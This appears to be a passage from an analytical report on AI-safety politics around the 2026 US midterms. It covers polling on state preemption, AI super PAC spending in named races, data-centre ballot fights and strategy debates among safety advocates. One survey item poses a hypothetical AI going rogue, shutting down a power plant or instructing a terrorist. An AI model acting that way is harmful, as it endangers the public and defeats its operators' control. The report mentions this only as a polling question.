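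Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative research group that had repeatedly warned against preemption. In IFS polls from June and November 2025, Americans opposed preemption by about three to one. For their January 2026 report, Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

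In the report's randomized experiment, each respondent read about one hypothetical candidate for their district, a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

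Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, among Republican voters as well as Democrats. It did not hurt Republican candidates elsewhere, and Republican voters in blue states even favoured candidates who supported it. Toscano and Stone nevertheless conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", a stronger claim than their blue-state result supports. They also caution against taking people's predictions about their own votes at face value.

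The survey also tested five quotations without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley that AI is installing "a rich and powerful elite", 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. The appeal to conscience drew more agreement than the attack on an elite, perhaps because the Pope's statement accused nobody and is hard to disagree with.

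About seven in ten voters wanted heavy fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, or gave instructions to a terrorist. Support in the red states was mostly at or above the national level. Safety advocates warn of these dangers, but a fine after the event is the remedy Sacks prefers. The survey doesn't show whether the same voters would support tests before release.

### Money in the midterms

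Companies and wealthy donors put most of their election money into super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and had just over $20 million left after the election.

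Transformer reported that Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans. All the AI committees together spent $79 million on congressional races, so the group either fell well short of its plan or spent the money in ways the tally leaves out, such as issue ads.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the pro-safety Public First network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that pays for a group's lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns. Blavity reported that the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee supported by technology workers and unions, describes itself as populist.

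The two large networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The Guardrails Alliance spent another $250,000 on two videos about the AI billionaires who wanted him to lose (Wimbish, The American Prospect).

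Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss doesn't look like a defeat for the cause. Bores's allies spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so he didn't lose because the industry outspent him. His supporters complained that the advertisements against him avoided his AI law and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells to the military. If they are right, his opponents' strategists didn't think voters would hold a safety law against him.

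After June the industry became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races as of late October. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million for the autumn into safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise the spread of data centres. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

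White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races. Six of them show how the AI money fared.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million from the Leading the Future side for Republican Darline Graham | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her | Don Davis, Democrat |
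| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Republican Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Republican Roger Marshall, partly from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton, Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican |

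(Stan puts the South Carolina sum at $4.8 million.) Republicans lost five of these races regardless of which side of the AI dispute had funded them, and Democrats won control of Congress. A bad year for Republicans explains the results better than voters' views on AI regulation do. The safety side can't cite Colorado as proof that its cause wins elections unless it can also explain the result in Alabama.

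Two of the contests involved AI more directly. Andrews made AI an issue in a conservative state by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". This message was a version of the resistance hypothesis, with left-wing politicians as the self-serving elite. Marshall lost, but $81,000 is too little spending to show much about whether the message works.

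In October, before the vote, the activist group Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Candidates who supported the rules faced threats from donors, but no comparable threat from any organized group of voters.

### Data centres

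Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms, Stan reports. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People living near the sites demanded limits without an expert having to persuade them, because they could see and hear the buildings and read their electricity bills. Direct costs like these helped turn drivers against fuel taxes, but with data centres they push people towards regulation.

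It is harder to say whether any of this concerns safety. Training and running powerful models takes enormous computing power, so AI development would slow if enough towns refused data centres. But a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, or abroad. A local ban also blocks a data centre whether it would train a dangerous model or run hospital software, and zoning decisions don't require companies to test models or report incidents.

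Some organizers see a less direct connection. *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups in AI politics by Gage, head of the progressive Higher Ground Institute, calls moratoriums on data centre construction the AI populists' main source of popular leverage. In this view, slowing construction makes politicians willing to consider a broader policy on AI. Gage adds that some in the same camp think data centres are the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation. Their worry is reasonable, because a company could end the local dispute by paying for its own electricity and then have no reason to accept inspectors.

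### Broader causes and the populist left

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join in this anger. For a decade they mostly tried to persuade elites. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, and the people they trained found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Critics now describe this influence as authority without accountability. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI. Advocates have since begun courting people who make social media videos.

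Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argued that the movement should broaden its agenda to include jobs, surveillance, deepfakes and the effects on children. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March had drawn at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He argued that Congress will eventually pass some AI law, and that whoever has got involved by then will shape it.

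Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaint will drop the one that ought to be central. Child safety bills and data-centre moratoriums attract crowds, and lawmakers could pass both without addressing extinction risk. McCoy's side can point to Sanders, the best-known populist in Congress, who was attacking oligarchs long before he talked about superintelligence. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone. By September he was proposing to ban it in the strictest safety bill in Congress, though the meeting may not have caused the bill.

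Broadening has another drawback, which affects researchers more than organizers. Knowing how to test a model for bioweapon skills doesn't make someone an authority on employment. If safety researchers lend their names to claims such as Sanders's chatbot-generated estimate of 100 million lost jobs, opponents can use those claims to discredit the researchers' stronger claims about safety.

In November, themayadecline (2026) made a more combative proposal on the forum LessWrong, writing as the person who had run the general election campaign of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and now advises the Guardrails Alliance. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* argues that AI safety is the same fight against corporate power that labour and the populist left have always waged. According to the post, any rule strong enough to reduce the danger will also cut the companies' profits, so campaigners should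 not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be allies when it matters, and Anthropic's reputation as the good company may be just branding. The post treats laws on lost jobs or chatbots in schools as part of the same struggle, because they cost the companies money too.

The first part of this is hard to dispute, and the leaked bill supports it. The last part doesn't follow. A ban on chatbots in classrooms would cost OpenAI money without preventing it from training a dangerous model. Treating the companies only as enemies would also mean losing some help, because Anthropic openly backed California's law and OpenAI employees funded campaigns against their own president's committee.

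Parts of the left are also reluctant partners. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that many on the left dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps sell it. The article disagrees with them and calls for unions and state regulators to act together. It also urges the left to stop treating whistleblowers as tech bros and blue-collar workers as class traitors.

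The usual objection to an alliance with the left is that it would turn Republicans against safety rules. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) answers that a popular cause survives partisan support. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce criticism from his opponents because the tariffs were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users of X agreed with him while insulting him. These examples are hand-picked, and climate policy is an obvious counterexample. But the post also recommends funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, so its strategy does not depend on the left alone.

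### The case against building a movement

In a 2025 essay, Leicht argued against creating a popular movement for AI safety. He told Transformer that advocates' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. John Sherman, a former television producer who now makes videos about AI risk, took this as an insult to ordinary people. "How dare you?" he wrote under the essay, adding that people believe their neighbours far more than experts. Leicht replied that he objected to strategically incubating a movement, not to people joining one. He said that nobody needs to build a movement people really want, and that a charge of astroturfing (faking grassroots support) would also discredit those who had joined on their own.

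Humans First has already faced that charge. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in The Dossier, names two men and says they incorporated the group in California as a project of effective altruists. It calls the conservatives who signed the group's founding document bipartisan decoration. Whether or not this account of the founding is true, it lets critics dismiss the dozens of Trump loyalists who signed the group's letter as props instead of answering their arguments.

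Movements are also hard to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after listeners found a clip in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. The man arrested for throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the attack. The public may well hold a campaign responsible for what its readers do, even though the campaign can't control them.

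Leicht's position also has a weakness, because if experts keep their distance from popular politics, industry lobbyists and populists will write the law. He concedes that insiders know far more than everyone else and says he has no solution to this.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the advocates' own conduct is part of the problem. He told a survey of safety experts that fundraising and back-room deals make it hard for outsiders to trust their motives, because sincere concern and deliberate power-seeking can produce the same behaviour. Another respondent, Daniel Filan of METR, said by analogy that "you might think that something was going wrong" if people worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies.

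Ngo wants the AI safety movement to think much harder about politics before it pushes for anything large. He argues that environmentalists did enormous harm by blocking nuclear power and housing, and that safety campaigners could do the same by concentrating control of AI in a few hands or by writing rules that impede safety research. His history is one-sided, as he partly admits, but the warning is useful because a law that helped incumbents would prove the capture argument right. Congress won't wait for the movement to finish thinking, though, and Ngo doesn't say what to support in the meantime.

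Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. This directly addresses the suspicion about Anthropic's shares. But humanists would still need money, and few other donors have paid for AI safety on that scale.

### Effects on the five charges

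| Strategy | Charges it would weaken | Risk to advocates' standing as independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden to jobs and everyday harms | Distance from ordinary life; closed entry | Moderate, if researchers vouch for claims outside their field |
| Join the populist left's fight with the companies | Self-interest presented as virtue | High among Republicans, lower among Democrats |
| Avoid building a mass movement | None | Low |
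| Think more about politics | Moral condescension, if it involves listening to critics | Low |
| Replace effective altruists as leaders | Self-interest presented as virtue; closed entry | Low, and it might improve their standing |

The charge that critics of safety advocates have the best evidence for is authority without accountability, and none of these strategies addresses it. Neither more protesters nor better strategists would make METR answerable to voters. A law would, if it licensed evaluators, made them publish their findings and let officials remove the bad ones. So only the legislation advocates are campaigning for can fix their weakest point in public, and until it passes they have to ask for trust without that accountability.

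The third strategy best protects experts' standing but does the least about the resentment, while the first two do the reverse. Advocates could try to do both by dividing the work, with evaluators staying out of elections and organizers not claiming to be neutral. Doctors who run clinical trials and patients who lobby for funding divide their work in a similar way. But if the same few donors pay for the testers, the campaigners and the advertisements, voters have no reason to believe these groups are separate. Evaluators who want the public to see them as independent would need other funders, preferably public ones, before the next campaign begins.
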